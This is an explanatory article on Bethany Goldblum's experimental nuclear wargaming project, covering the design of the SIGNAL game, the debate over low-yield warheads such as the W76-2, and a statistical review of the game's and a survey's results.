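# Bethany Goldblum's experimental wargames on nuclear crises and emerging technology

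## Goldblum and the origins of the Project on Nuclear Gaming

Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and only one side had them. Researchers therefore have very little evidence about what makes leaders use them. Bethany Goldblum, a nuclear scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying this problem in 2017 as director of the Project on Nuclear Gaming, a collaboration with two US nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore. Her team turned wargames, which armed forces had long used for training and planning, into controlled experiments, mainly to test whether certain specialized nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely.

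Older wars are a poor substitute for the missing data. In Sandia Lab News' *Calling Gamers*, Jason Reinhardt, a Sandia systems analyst on the project, doubted that anyone can learn much about a twenty-first-century cyberattack from the Peloponnesian War. He said even Cold War concepts fit awkwardly now that countries are so much more interconnected. Simulations and formal models don't depend on historical cases, but they contain no people, which Andrew Reddie, who worked on the project as a doctoral student in political science, called a major problem in *The Game's Afoot*, a Berkeley Risk and Security Lab podcast episode he recorded with Goldblum. Governments have often used games instead. Military and political leaders played hundreds of them during the Cold War to predict how a nuclear war might go, according to VICE's *Scientists Want You to Play a Video Game to Help Them Understand*.

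### What wargames are for

A wargame is an exercise in which people make the decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences within it. Goldblum defines it as "a human-directed simulation of warfare". The simulation can be tactical (how a unit fights), operational (how commanders run a campaign) or strategic (how a state uses its armed forces, economy and diplomacy). She excludes calculations that only use experts' estimates of what will happen next, because the experts do not direct the play. Reddie told Lawfare that the players also contend with a scenario or another team, and that the situation continues to develop, for a few hours or for more than a week. A questionnaire lacks this continuity because nothing follows from the respondent's answers.

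People play wargames to teach, to explore and to analyze. Condoleezza Rice, the former US secretary of state, gave an example of what players learn when she opened *Women of Wargaming*, a Hoover Institution panel discussion on 14 March 2025 at which Goldblum also spoke. In 1989 Rice, then a Soviet specialist on the White House staff, reluctantly took part in a game about a strike on the United States. She drew on that experience as national security adviser on 11 September 2001, when she spoke to Vladimir Putin to keep the two countries from raising their military alerts in response to each other. It also led her to have her deputy tell every US post abroad that the government was still functioning.

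Exploration means playing through a situation nobody has faced yet to find out what planners have overlooked. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, ran wargames of a Russian attack on the Baltic states. Stacie Pettyjohn, who led wargaming at RAND, told the Hoover Institution panel that the analysts found NATO could not hold the territory with a handful of local units and air power. She said the finding started the effort that put NATO battle groups in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania.

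Goldblum is mostly interested in using games for analysis, where researchers state a hypothesis and use games to test it. She regards this as the newer use, and says an article she and her colleagues published in *Science* in 2018 helped promote it.

Nuclear war is a difficult subject for all of these purposes because players seldom reach it. Pettyjohn said that it is hard to get players to cross the nuclear threshold, the point at which a conflict passes from conventional to nuclear weapons, and that designers who want to study a nuclear strike almost always have to script one. She remembered being shocked by an exception, a televised game about Taiwan in which some of the experts playing China chose to use a nuclear weapon. Goldblum had heard from others that games with senior military leaders often stop once nuclear use comes up. A scripted strike can still help officials think about how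 they would manage the aftermath. But Goldblum's team wanted to know why a player would order a strike, and they couldn't learn that from a game in which the designer had already made the decision.

### What makes a game an experiment

Traditional wargames also yield too few results for statistical analysis. A typical game brings senior officials together once to talk through a scenario. "You may only get an idea of how these specific people would react," Goldblum said in *Bringing out the science of wargames*, a Berkeley news release (Vu, 2019). According to Sandia Lab News, such games also cannot support statistical conclusions because they happen too rarely and because researchers cannot easily combine the outcomes of games that use different scenarios.

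Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming program, used to run classified games at the Naval War College in which half a dozen experts served as umpires and decided together what a cyberattack had done. When she later reviewed their rulings, she found that the experts had all leaned in the same direction, although nobody knew what the attacks would do.

An experimental wargame addresses these problems through repetition and fixed rules. Researchers run the same game many times, with one feature present in the treatment games and absent from the control games. They assign players to the two versions at random, so the groups should not differ systematically. If outcomes then differ by more than chance would explain, the feature is the likely cause. Written rules replace the umpires, so every group faces the same game world. The rules also include the designers' guesses about how a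 technology works, and Goldblum told the Hoover audience that designers have to think about how those guesses affect what players decide.

She also claims that an experiment needs less realism than an ordinary wargame. Suppose players launch nuclear weapons in 30 of 100 control games, while real leaders in the same position would do so in 2 of 100 crises. The control result would be worthless as a forecast. But if players launch in 45 of 100 treatment games, which add one feature, the increase still suggests that the feature pushes people toward nuclear use, because whatever made the players reckless was present in both versions.

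This is a good argument, but it assumes that the unrealistic part of the game does not change how people respond to the feature being tested. If reckless players welcome a new weapon that cautious players would leave alone, the comparison is misleading, and running more games will not fix it. Goldblum partly allows for this, since she says only that the bias will be smaller.

### Goldblum's route to wargaming

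Goldblum came to wargaming from physics. In *Interview with PPNT director Bethany Goldblum* (2021), published by the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), she described growing up in a very small town in Louisiana, studying mathematics and chemistry at a college in Colorado, and enrolling in law school, which she gave up after a six-week summer course in nuclear chemistry. In 2003, as a doctoral student at Berkeley, she attended IGCC's first Public Policy and Nuclear Threats (PPNT) boot camp, a summer program on the history, law, technology and policy of nuclear weapons. She was drawn to weapons design at the time because she liked the physics, but she left the boot camp thinking that scientists share responsibility for what others do with their work.

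She received her doctorate in nuclear engineering in 2007. According to an IGCC biography (2022), she then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Berkeley, joined the nuclear engineering faculty at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, in August 2010, and returned to Berkeley in January 2012. Most of her research is technical work unrelated to games. She develops neutron detectors and other ways to check that nuclear material is where it should be and serves peaceful purposes. She also measures the probabilities of nuclear reactions, which engineers use to model nuclear systems.

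Alongside her laboratory work, Goldblum has spent much of her career training other people. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the US nuclear weapons program, set up the Nuclear Science and Security Consortium in 2011 to prepare students for work in nuclear security, much of it at the national laboratories. *Educating the Next Generation of Nuclear Experts* (Vujic and Goldblum, 2021) reports that the consortium supported 551 people in its first decade and that they completed 311 degrees. About 43 percent of its alumni then worked at the national laboratories or elsewhere in government. Goldblum was executive director through two rounds of funding. In December 2025, NNSA announced another $25 million over five years for a group of nine universities and six national laboratories (NNSA, 2025).

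Older biographies give her various titles. The July 2026 speakers' list for IGCC's *Public Policy and Nuclear Threats Boot Camp* (2026) lists her as an associate professor of nuclear engineering at Berkeley, a faculty scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and director of the consortium. She directed the boot camp from 2014 to 2024, according to IGCC's *Bethany Goldblum*, and Neil Narang, a political scientist, now directs it.

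This background bears on the wargames, which apply a scientist's way of working to the decisions policymakers face. The Krell Institute's *UC Berkeley Nuclear Scientist to Receive Corones Award* (2020) reported that the selection committee for the leadership prize praised her for teaching young engineers, physicists, political scientists and policy students "a common language around nuclear threats". She attributes the need for one to a difference in how scientists and policymakers work. Scientists draw a boundary around a problem, make assumptions and try to reach a conclusion, she told IGCC, while policymakers have to choose with the information and time they have, often with no right answer available.

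### The project's people and money

Goldblum says she "just stumbled into" wargaming. She was about to board a flight when a colleague at the national laboratories phoned to ask whether she wanted to take part in a wargaming project. She knew little about the subject but agreed, partly because the project was only a proposal, one of many competing for the same money. After it was funded, she discovered that she was the project director. She told the Hoover Institution panel that she "learned on the fly."

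Although the phone call came about by chance, Goldblum was a natural choice because she already ran a consortium that linked Berkeley to the weapons laboratories. The new project drew on that consortium for Berkeley's share of the work.

The money came from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, which had invited proposals on how new technology might raise the risk of nuclear war. It received 50 proposals and funded eight, for a total of just over $3 million. The foundation's *Eight Grants to Address Emerging Threats in Nuclear Security* lists $500,000 for Berkeley and its two partners, the largest of the eight awards. The foundation favored teams that combined technical and policy expertise, spanned several institutions and included early-career researchers.

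Berkeley's grant was to study "tailored effects and low-yield, high precision nuclear weapons" through games that would present national experts and university students with escalation dilemmas. A tailored nuclear weapon is designed for a particular effect, such as a small, accurate blast or a strong electromagnetic pulse that disables electronics. Some scholars feared that such weapons would lower the threshold for using nuclear weapons, while others expected them to raise it by making the threat of retaliation more believable.

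Carnegie announced the grants on 25 September 2017, according to Reinhardt's (2019) slides about the project, *Gaming Methods for Studying Deterrence in Hypothetical Escalation Scenarios*. The team planned to spend the first of the two funded years, US fiscal year 2018, on background research, discussion-based games, and building a board game and an online game. It planned to collect and analyze data in the second. Reinhardt stresses that the project did not assess any actual national policy or conflict. Its game, SIGNAL, puts players in charge of imaginary countries. *Experimental wargaming and quantitative analysis* (Lakkaraju and Reddie, 2019) reports that Livermore hosted a tabletop exercise with an early, discussion-based version of SIGNAL in May 2018.

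Goldblum directed the project but was not its principal investigator, the person who formally leads a grant. Vu reported that by May 2019 Michael Nacht, a professor at Berkeley's Goldman School of Public Policy, held that role. Nacht had been an assistant secretary of defense in 2009 and 2010. He helped structure the game and analyze its data, and he brought in the two laboratories. Their co-principal investigators were Sheryl Hingorani, a senior manager for systems analysis at Sandia, and Wes Spain of Livermore. Reddie was still a doctoral candidate.

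Sandia contributed experience with experimental games, and Livermore contributed knowledge of weapons effects and international security. Berkeley students built much of the game. Jonathan Whetzel of Sandia guided a group of students from computer science and the School of Information, who had a prototype of the online game working in four months. Goldblum recalled that laboratory staff came to campus and spent days "locked in a room" with the Berkeley team, devising the game and playing out scenarios. She was the only nuclear physicist among social scientists, mathematicians and game developers.

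### The Berkeley Risk and Security Lab

Reddie later continued the work at the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, which he launched in 2022, according to the *BISG Annual Report 2024* (2024) of the Berkeley Institute for Security and Governance, which houses the lab. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, provided $1.86 million in seed funding. According to the charity's grant page, *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab*, the lab's purpose is to study existential threats from "frontier military technologies", including what governments can do about the risks of autonomous systems in military use. Founders Pledge counted the Project on Nuclear Gaming as part of the track record of the lab's scholars, along with work for the State Department on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command and control.

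Goldblum sits on the lab's faculty advisory board, according to her Lawfare author page, but she did not found the lab and does not run it. Founders Pledge identified Reddie as its leader. It listed the faculty directors as Nacht, former homeland security secretary Janet Napolitano, and Chris Hoofnagle, who works on technology law. At Hoover, Goldblum also described the lab as a center led by Reddie. On the lab's podcast, Reddie introduced her as the person "to blame for my own foray into wargaming", and the two still write together about the subject.

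## The case for experimental wargames and the design of SIGNAL

Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues (2018) made their case to scientists at large in *Next-generation wargames*, published in *Science* that December. They argued that games could produce large datasets on human decisions, which researchers could analyze statistically and check by repeating the games. Costs had fallen, so a small team could now use inexpensive game-building software and rented cloud computing to put a game online for a very large number of players, and social scientists already knew how to run experiments on people.

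### The trouble with playing once

Goldblum and Reddie (2023) set out the argument more fully in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, an article for Lawfare. They accept traditional wargames as a way to teach or explore, but argue that designers and players tend to believe a game shows what would generally happen, which a game played once cannot do.

Suppose officials play through a crisis in which one side has a new missile, and the game ends in nuclear war. Nobody can tell whether the missile contributed to the war, because nobody has played the same crisis without it. Another group might also have kept the peace with the same missile in play. A single game therefore shows one possible future, but not how likely it is. Running a series of games doesn't help if the organizers keep changing the design, and Goldblum and Reddie give a series called DEGRE as an example.

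Goldblum and Reddie also distrust the white cell, the group of non-players who take each side's orders, decide what happens and set up the next move. Schneider's umpires did this job, and they all leaned the same way in judging cyberattacks. Goldblum and Reddie worry that a white cell could deliberately steer a game toward the result its sponsor needs to justify a weapons program, which would be worse than honest error. They name no game in which this happened.

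Goldblum and Reddie's remedy is the experimental wargame, which uses random assignment and fixed rules. To find out whether hypersonic weapons (very fast, maneuverable missiles) make the world less stable, they would compare how often players struck first with nuclear weapons in games with and without hypersonic weapons. The game should also record each move as it happens, so researchers don't have to reconstruct decisions from notes of a conversation. They also want other teams to be able to repeat the experiment and see whether they get the same answer, so the project published SIGNAL's rules and an account of its design.

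### The objection from RAND

Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues (2019) soon challenged the *Science* article in *Applying wargames to real-world policies*, a letter the journal printed that March. They argued that statistically significant results may be irrelevant to policy if the players are unlike the people who would make the real decisions. On their view, a defense secretary might learn nothing from a thousand games played by students, even if those games showed very precisely how students behave. Pettyjohn, who described RAND's Baltic games to the Hoover audience, was one of the letter's five authors.

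The objection is serious because experts and amateurs might respond differently to the weapon itself, and comparing treatment games with control games wouldn't correct for that. An official who has spent years thinking about escalation could see a low-yield nuclear weapon as dangerously ambiguous, while a student might see it as an easier way to win a hex.

*Science* printed a reply from Goldblum and her co-authors alongside the letter. Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap*, cite the reply for the view that whether non-experts act like military officers or security professionals is an empirical question. They argue that researchers should test this rather than count it as a limitation of the method. They add that earlier studies found cognitive biases in both groups, though perhaps different ones, and that amateurs' games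 would still be useful for showing the range of strategies people might try.

The reply is right about the method, since experts can play experimental games too. But any particular result from amateurs remains a doubtful guide to policy until someone has tested it with experts. That is hard to do because experts are few and busy, and an experiment needs many games. SIGNAL's designers recruited military and national security personnel where they could, along with students and members of the general public.

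Wargamers at the Naval War College later defended expert judgment on different grounds in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine. They wrote that dismissing a traditional game for not being "data-driven" enough is like criticizing a historian for not using regression analysis. Goldblum and Reddie could accept most of this, since they object only to using such a game as evidence of what a weapon causes.

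### Three goals that conflict

Even with the right players, a designer has to compromise. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023), a book chapter Goldblum co-wrote, describes a "trilemma" between analytical utility, contextual realism and player engagement. Analytical utility is how well a game isolates and measures the behavior researchers want to study. Contextual realism is how closely it matches the real world. Player engagement is how absorbed the players are and how much they care about the outcome.

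More realism usually means more detail, and each extra detail is another possible explanation for the result. Detail can also make the game tedious, for example if a player who leads a country has to choose the rations and uniforms for thousands of troops. A very simple game produces the cleanest measurements, but bored players may choose at random, which makes the measurements worthless. If designers add options to keep players interested, they need more games to detect the same effect.

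In the International Crisis War Game, which Schneider helped develop, experts play members of a national cabinet for three hours. The adversary's moves follow a script, so every team faces the same crisis. Reddie and colleagues consider this excellent for analysis, but it has the drawback that a team's decisions in the first round don't affect the second. SIGNAL instead has live opponents who can lie, retaliate and change sides, which gives players more reason to care about their decisions but also makes every game unfold differently.

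### The world of SIGNAL

SIGNAL stands for Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands. The team made a discussion-based tabletop version, a board game and an online game that runs in a web browser. In *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, the designers' account of their choices, Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) report that a board game session took four hours, including instruction, and an online game took one hour.

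Three players each lead a country, Green, Purple or Orange, on a map of hexagons, or hexes. *SIGNAL Game Manual* (Armenta, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2020) gives Green 44 hexes, Purple 42 and Orange 37. Gray neutral states of three hexes each lie among them. Only Green and Purple have nuclear weapons, so Orange gets better starting resources and a bonus point to compensate. In online play, the three countries won about equally often.

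The game lasts five rounds, and all players have the same three goals. Two are economic: to build the most towns, cities and military bases, and to control the most resources. The third is to lose as little home territory as possible. For each goal, the best player gets two points, the next gets one and the last gets none, with ties shared. The player with the highest total wins.

The rules don't require players to fight, but the resources on the map give them reasons to. Iron makes building cheaper, oil makes conventional attacks and defenses cheaper, precious metals bring in coins, and food supports the population. Each nuclear power starts short of either iron or oil, while Orange has a surplus of both, so trade is worthwhile from the first round. The neutral states have resources too, and players can fight over them without threatening anyone's survival. These states covered about 17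 percent of the map but received 39 percent of the tokens that players used to mark possible actions.

Letchford and colleagues designed the game for three players mainly to make cooperation possible. One player's gain in the final score is always someone else's loss, so two players would have little reason to help each other. With three, any two can benefit by working together against the third.

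Each player holds a set of action cards. The manual describes the main military ones as follows.

| Card | What it does | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry or naval strike | Occupies a hex | 28 to 97 percent, depending on the target and its defenses |
| Conventional missile strike | Destroys the buildings or occupying force on a hex, which players can later rebuild or reoccupy | Certain |
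| Cyberattack | Disables infrastructure for the round, on one hex or on that hex and all its neighbors | 91 percent |
| High-yield nuclear weapon | Destroys the target hex and two neighbors for the rest of the game | Certain |
| Low-yield nuclear weapon | Destroys one hex for the rest of the game | Certain |
| Electromagnetic pulse nuclear weapon | Disables infrastructure on the target hex and all its neighbors for the round | Certain |

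In control games, Green and Purple have only the high-yield nuclear card. In treatment games they also have the low-yield and pulse cards. Everything else stays the same.

Published descriptions of the game differ on how many hexes a high-yield card destroys. Reddie and Goldblum (2023) write in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, their paper on the game's results, that a high-yield card destroys six hexes, a low-yield card destroys one, and a pulse card disables the infrastructure on one. In the manual, a high-yield card destroys only three hexes, in one of six patterns that the game picks at random. The difference matters for interpreting the experiment because the low-yield weapon does a sixth of the high-yield weapon's damage under the paper's description and a third under the manual's.

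### How a round works

A round begins with the signaling phase, which lasts up to five minutes online. All three players act at once. They place up to twelve tokens on hexes where they might do something, and lay up to eight action cards face down, for one coin each. The other players can see whether a card is nuclear, conventional or for building, but not which card it is or which token it goes with. Players can therefore bluff, and they can take a card back if a threat or a deal changes their minds. Meanwhile they trade and negotiate, publicly or in private. The game carries out trades of coins and resources but doesn't enforce promises.

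In the action phase, players take turns either paying to use one of the cards on one of the tokens or passing. The game draws a new random turn order for every rotation so that nobody always moves first. The phase ends when all three players pass in the same rotation. Players can use only cards and hexes from the signaling phase, so a player who didn't prepare to retaliate has to wait until the next round.

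In the upkeep phase, players collect income and resources, and anyone with too little food must give up towns, bases or other infrastructure until they can feed the rest of their population. Damaged infrastructure recovers, and every card, including the nuclear ones, returns to its owner.

An invented round from a treatment game, using the manual's blast sizes, shows how these rules work together. Purple has the only military base in a neutral state that contains oil. The base makes the state Purple's ally and lets Purple use its oil. Green has no oil and wants this source.

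During the signaling phase, Green puts one token on the oil hex and another on Purple's base, then lays down an infantry strike and a low-yield nuclear weapon. Purple sees one conventional card and one nuclear card, but doesn't know which nuclear weapon it is or whether Green means to use it. Purple offers to rent out the oil for a round, but Green thinks the price is too high. Purple then lays down a defense card and a high-yield nuclear weapon, with tokens on the oil hex and a Green city. Orange privately promises to help Purple if Green uses a nuclear weapon.

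Purple moves first in the action phase and defends the oil hex, which cuts an infantry attack's chance of success there from 92 to 42 percent. Green attacks anyway and fails. Orange passes. In the next rotation Green moves first and uses the low-yield weapon on Purple's base, which ends Purple's alliance and access to the oil. Purple retaliates against the city, destroying it and two neighboring hexes in Green's territory. Orange does nothing, and soon everyone passes. In the upkeep phase Green loses the city's income, and the three lost hexes count against Green's territory score.

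In a control game, Green would have had only the high-yield card. Using it on the base would have destroyed two more hexes, quite possibly including the oil that Green wanted. The smaller weapon removes that reason for restraint, which is one way it could make nuclear use more likely. Smaller weapons could also make nuclear use less likely. If Purple had openly threatened a small nuclear strike in return, Green might have found the threat easier to believe and left the base alone. A conventional missile would also have destroyed the base, but Purple could have rebuilt it. The designers provided close conventional substitutes like this one so that no player would feel forced to use a nuclear weapon.

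The online game logs every token, card, trade and message, including cards that a player lays down and then withdraws. Lakkaraju and colleagues classified each round of early board games by its most serious action, from peace through threats and conventional attacks to nuclear exchange, so that they could trace how the games escalated. The invented round would count as a nuclear exchange, and this classification would not show Green's failed infantry attack.

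### Running the game online

Putting the game online made hundreds of plays feasible, but Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju (2021) recall in *Experiences with SIGNAL* that people complained of waiting several minutes for opponents. Although thousands had tried the game, the site often had fewer than three players at once. The team advertised set playing times, and some members took "play duty", logging in when automatically notified that somebody was waiting. If a player dropped out, the others could continue with a computer-controlled replacement. The researchers later removed games with project members or computer players from the data.

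Some participants ignored the game's goals. A few tried to arrange a peaceful three-way tie, which the scoring makes impossible, and others provoked their opponents for fun or fired nuclear weapons at random. This behavior adds noise to both versions of the game, but it would bias the comparison only if one version encouraged more of it, for instance because players who want to cause trouble enjoy having extra weapons to try. Letchford and colleagues found that tutorials and a practice round reduced bad opening moves, but the extra teaching left less time to collect data.

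### What the design gives up

The designers invented the countries because players bring assumptions about real ones to the game. In tests of early versions, players treated a large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, although the map had no such labels. The team then drew shapes that resembled nothing on a real map and avoided having a red country, which players might have taken for an enemy. Using invented countries helps internal validity, which is how well a study shows that the feature it varied caused the difference in results. Reddie and Goldblum acknowledge a trade-off with external validity, which is how well the results hold outside the study. A real leader deciding whether to use a low-yield weapon against Russia would be influenced by beliefs about Russia that the game leaves out.

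Shared, public goals involve a similar trade-off. They ensure that players in different games don't fight for different reasons, and they let the same person play more than once. But real governments have to guess what their rivals want, and a wrong guess can cause a war. SIGNAL leaves out that risk because its players know each other's goals, though they can still misread each other's plans.

Players also know when the game will end. Letchford and colleagues considered a random ending but needed sessions to fit a schedule, and they expect the known last round to affect behavior. It probably makes attacks more tempting. A player who attacks late in the fifth round has to fear only the cards opponents have already laid down, since there is no sixth round in which to retaliate.

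SIGNAL's treatment of nuclear restraint is harder to judge. Playing a nuclear card costs about as much as playing other military cards and carries no special penalty. The designers reasoned that a built-in penalty would discourage the behavior they wanted to study, so they left players to set their own norms through threats, alliances and promises. That is sensible, but leaving out the penalty is also an assumption about the world. Nuclear cards always work, while infantry attacks often fail, and a player who destroys a city faces no public outrage. If moral revulsion deters leaders more from using large nuclear weapons than small ones, SIGNAL could underestimate how much the smaller weapons tempt them.

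SIGNAL also doesn't model how long actions take. Building a town and launching a missile each take one turn, because the designers didn't want to favor weapons that leaders can use quickly. Players act one at a time, and no attack can eliminate an opponent's nuclear cards, so no player has to launch immediately for fear of losing their arsenal.

This affects one of the main arguments about low-yield weapons. The political scientist Vipin Narang has warned that a country under attack could not tell whether an incoming missile carried a small warhead or a large one, and might respond as if it were large. SIGNAL reproduces some of this uncertainty in the signaling phase, when a nuclear card lies face down. But once a player uses the card, everyone sees which weapon it is before anyone has to respond.

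## What SIGNAL found about low-yield nuclear weapons

While Goldblum's team was designing SIGNAL, US officials and scholars were arguing about a real low-yield weapon like those in the game. In February 2018 the Trump administration's Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy, called for a low-yield warhead for the Trident missiles on US submarines. The standard W76 warhead has a yield of about 100 kilotons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Low-Yield, Submarine-Launched Nuclear Warhead* (2021), and the new version, the W76-2, may have less than 10.

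### The dispute over the W76-2

Supporters of the warhead imagined Russia losing a conventional war. Russia might use one small nuclear weapon and bet that the United States would back down, because US submarines could only respond with far larger warheads. US aircraft could already deliver low-yield weapons, but Russian air defenses might stop them. If Russia knew that a submarine could also respond with a low-yield weapon, supporters argued, it would have less reason to strike. John Rood, the Pentagon's policy chief, told reporters that the warhead would be "very stabilizing", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *US Deploys New Low-Yield Nuclear Submarine Warhead*.

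Critics expected low-yield weapons to make the United States more likely to use nuclear weapons, because officials might find it easier to consider using a smaller one. Supporters answered that the country had deployed low-yield weapons throughout the Cold War, with no sign that having them made it more likely to use them.

Narang (2018), in *The Discrimination Problem*, objected mainly to putting the low-yield warhead on the Trident missile, which can carry up to eight high-yield warheads. An early-warning system can detect where a missile came from and perhaps its type, but not the yield of its warheads. Russia would therefore have to treat a single launch as the start of an all-out attack, since it could lose millions of people if it waited and guessed wrong. Even a small explosion wouldn't prove that the warhead was low-yield, because a high-yield warhead that had partly failed would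 look much the same. A country that feared losing its arsenal, such as North Korea, might launch all of it before the first missile landed.

*Discrimination Details Matter* (Long, 2018) replied eight days later that Russia already had this problem. Britain and the United States draw their Trident missiles from a common pool, and Britain had deployed a low-yield warhead on its missiles for decades. Russia could not tell a British launch from an American one, so Long argued that the W76-2 would change little. He added that New START, the treaty that limited deployed US and Russian warheads, almost certainly kept each US Trident to five warheads or fewer, and that Russian inspectors could check the number. He also thought Russia would probably recognize a single launch as a limited reply if it had just used a small nuclear weapon itself.

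Long can no longer rely on inspections under New START, which expired in February 2026 and has not been replaced (Kristensen and Korda 2026, *World nuclear forces*). His point about British missiles still stands, but it shows only that the W76-2 adds little to an existing danger, not that Russia would interpret a launch correctly.

The Navy deployed the warhead anyway. Naval News' *W76-2 low-yield warhead deployed on US Navy SSBN submarines* quotes Rood as saying on 4 February 2020 that it "strengthens deterrence". Late in the same administration, Defense Secretary Mark Esper played in a wargame against Russia held by US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. The command then announced that the game had shown a need for tactical nuclear weapons. Schneider, describing this episode at the Hoover Institution panel, said that defense secretaries almost never play and that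 the military almost never publicizes such results. She suspected an attempt to influence the debate.

SIGNAL's players see which weapon an opponent has used before they respond, so the game can't settle the argument between Narang and Long. It is still relevant to the wider dispute between the warhead's supporters and critics.

### The results of 425 games

Reddie and Goldblum compared 209 control games with 216 treatment games. The players came from a convenience sample (people the team could easily reach), a Berkeley laboratory for social science experiments, and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A game counted only if it lasted at least three full rounds, nobody dropped out, and all three players answered questions about their backgrounds. Players asked one another for no-first-use agreements and nuclear protection, and made and broke alliances.

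The main outcome is whether anyone in a game used a nuclear weapon of any type. Reddie and Goldblum analyzed it with logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x

Here p is the probability of nuclear use, and x is 1 in treatment games and 0 in control games. The estimate of b₀ is 0.981, so the odds of nuclear use in control games were e^0.981, or about 2.67 to 1, which means players used nuclear weapons in 73 percent of those games. The estimate of b₁, the effect of the tailored weapons, is 0.021, with a standard error of 0.218. Adding b₁ to b₀ gives 1.002, which also corresponds to 73 percent for the treatment games. The odds ratio, or treatment odds divided by control odds, is e^0.021, or 1.02, where 1 would mean no difference.

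Reddie and Goldblum published coefficients rather than shares, so the shares in this table are converted from those coefficients. The counts are the whole numbers that reproduce them, and the intervals are calculated from the standard errors. The last two rows come from a survey they ran for comparison.

| Outcome | Without tailored weapons | With tailored weapons | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
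| Game: any nuclear use | 152 of 209 (73%) | 158 of 216 (73%) | 1.02 (0.67 to 1.57) |
| Game: any nuclear use, last round left out | 127 of 209 (61%) | 142 of 216 (66%) | 1.24 (0.83 to 1.84) |
| Game: high-yield use | 149 of 209 (71%) | 149 of 216 (69%) | 0.90 (0.59 to 1.36) |
| Survey: recommended any nuclear use | 34 of 104 (33%) | 67 of 104 (64%) | 3.73 (2.10 to 6.62) |
| Survey: recommended high-yield use | 34 of 104 (33%) | 21 of 104 (20%) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.98) |

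The two groups of games had almost identical results, but this does not show that tailored weapons have no effect. The interval for the main result runs from a one-third decrease in the odds of nuclear use to an increase of more than half, or from roughly eight percentage points fewer games with nuclear use to nine points more. In Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war*, Goldblum gave the effect as 2 percent, plus or minus 20 percent, and said "we really can't say much" without more data. Her margin is about one standard error, so the usual 95 percent margin would be about twice as wide.

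The net effect could also be near zero because low-yield weapons tempted some players to strike and deterred others, as the two sides in the W76-2 debate predict. Counting the games with nuclear use would not separate these effects. The result provides very little evidence about electromagnetic pulse weapons, which made up just under 4 percent of nuclear use.

Reddie and Goldblum repeated the analysis without the last round, when players had little retaliation to fear. The gap grew to about five points, still well within what chance could produce. It grew because nuclear use first appeared in the last round in 25 control games but only 16 treatment games, so tailored weapons may have brought nuclear use forward without making it more common overall. Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta (2023), in *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories*, describe a similar pattern in which games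 with any conflict generally escalated faster when tailored weapons were available. They label this preliminary and for illustration only, and testing it would need a separate experiment.

Reddie and Goldblum also analyze the data by player, with 850 records for the two nuclear-armed players in each game, and they find it reassuring that the result agrees with the game-level one. But the player-level analysis seems to count the same result twice. The coefficient is again 0.021, and the standard error is smaller by exactly the factor expected from doubling the data. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit that doubles if every record appears twice, goes from −248.129 to −496.257. Apparently both nuclear-armed players were marked as users whenever either of them used a nuclear weapon. The model of who used nuclear weapons first doesn't provide independent confirmation either, because each game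 with nuclear use has exactly one first user, though it can still show what kind of player went first.

### Did smaller weapons replace larger ones?

Even if tailored weapons don't change how often games go nuclear, players might use them in place of high-yield weapons. Reddie and Goldblum write that both the game and the survey support this idea, but only the survey result is statistically significant. In the game, high-yield use fell from 71 to 69 percent, which could easily be chance.

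There is also a small inconsistency in the game data. Control players had only high-yield nuclear weapons, so the number of control games with nuclear use should equal the number with high-yield use, but the regressions imply 152 and 149, respectively. The article doesn't explain this three-game discrepancy, which is too small to change the conclusion but not trivial compared with a difference of two percentage points.

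Of the 158 treatment games that went nuclear, 149 included at least one high-yield strike, so players used only low-yield weapons in about nine. Players could still have substituted low-yield strikes for some high-yield ones in the 149, because a game with five low-yield strikes and one high-yield strike counts the same as a game with six high-yield strikes. Counting each type of strike would be a more sensitive test.

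### The survey

The survey gave 208 people three written scenarios based on situations in the game. In the first, an adversary plans a military base in a neighboring country. In the second, an unidentified attacker carries out a cyberattack, and the third involves a nuclear threat. Respondents advised their country's leader and could recommend as many responses as they liked. In the comparison that matches SIGNAL, both countries had either only high-yield weapons or both high-yield and tailored weapons.

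About 33 percent of respondents without tailored weapons recommended nuclear use at some point, compared with 64 percent of those with them. Reddie and Goldblum's text gives the coefficient for having these weapons as 1.136, but their table gives 1.316, and only the second figure fits the other numbers in its column. They also describe respondents with tailored weapons as about three times as likely to use nuclear weapons, which confuses odds with probability. The share recommending nuclear use roughly doubled, while the odds rose by a factor of 3.7.

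The survey also shows people substituting tailored weapons for high-yield ones, which the game doesn't clearly show. With tailored weapons available, high-yield recommendations fell from 33 to 20 percent. But the tailored weapons added far more nuclear recommendations than they made milder. Compared with the group without them, 13 fewer people recommended a high-yield weapon, while 33 more recommended some kind of nuclear use.

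Many of these recommendations were not first choices. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only people who ranked a nuclear option first, the figures dropped to 9 of 104 without tailored weapons and 16 of 104 with them, and the difference was no longer significant. They infer that respondents may have preferred other measures, but that tailored weapons put nuclear use "squarely on the table".

### Why the game and the survey disagree

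The two results differ by more than chance would explain, since the game's interval ends at 1.57 and the survey's starts at 2.10. Goldblum suggested at the Hoover panel that immersion might be the reason. People may feel more responsible for what they do in a wargame than for what they answer in a survey.

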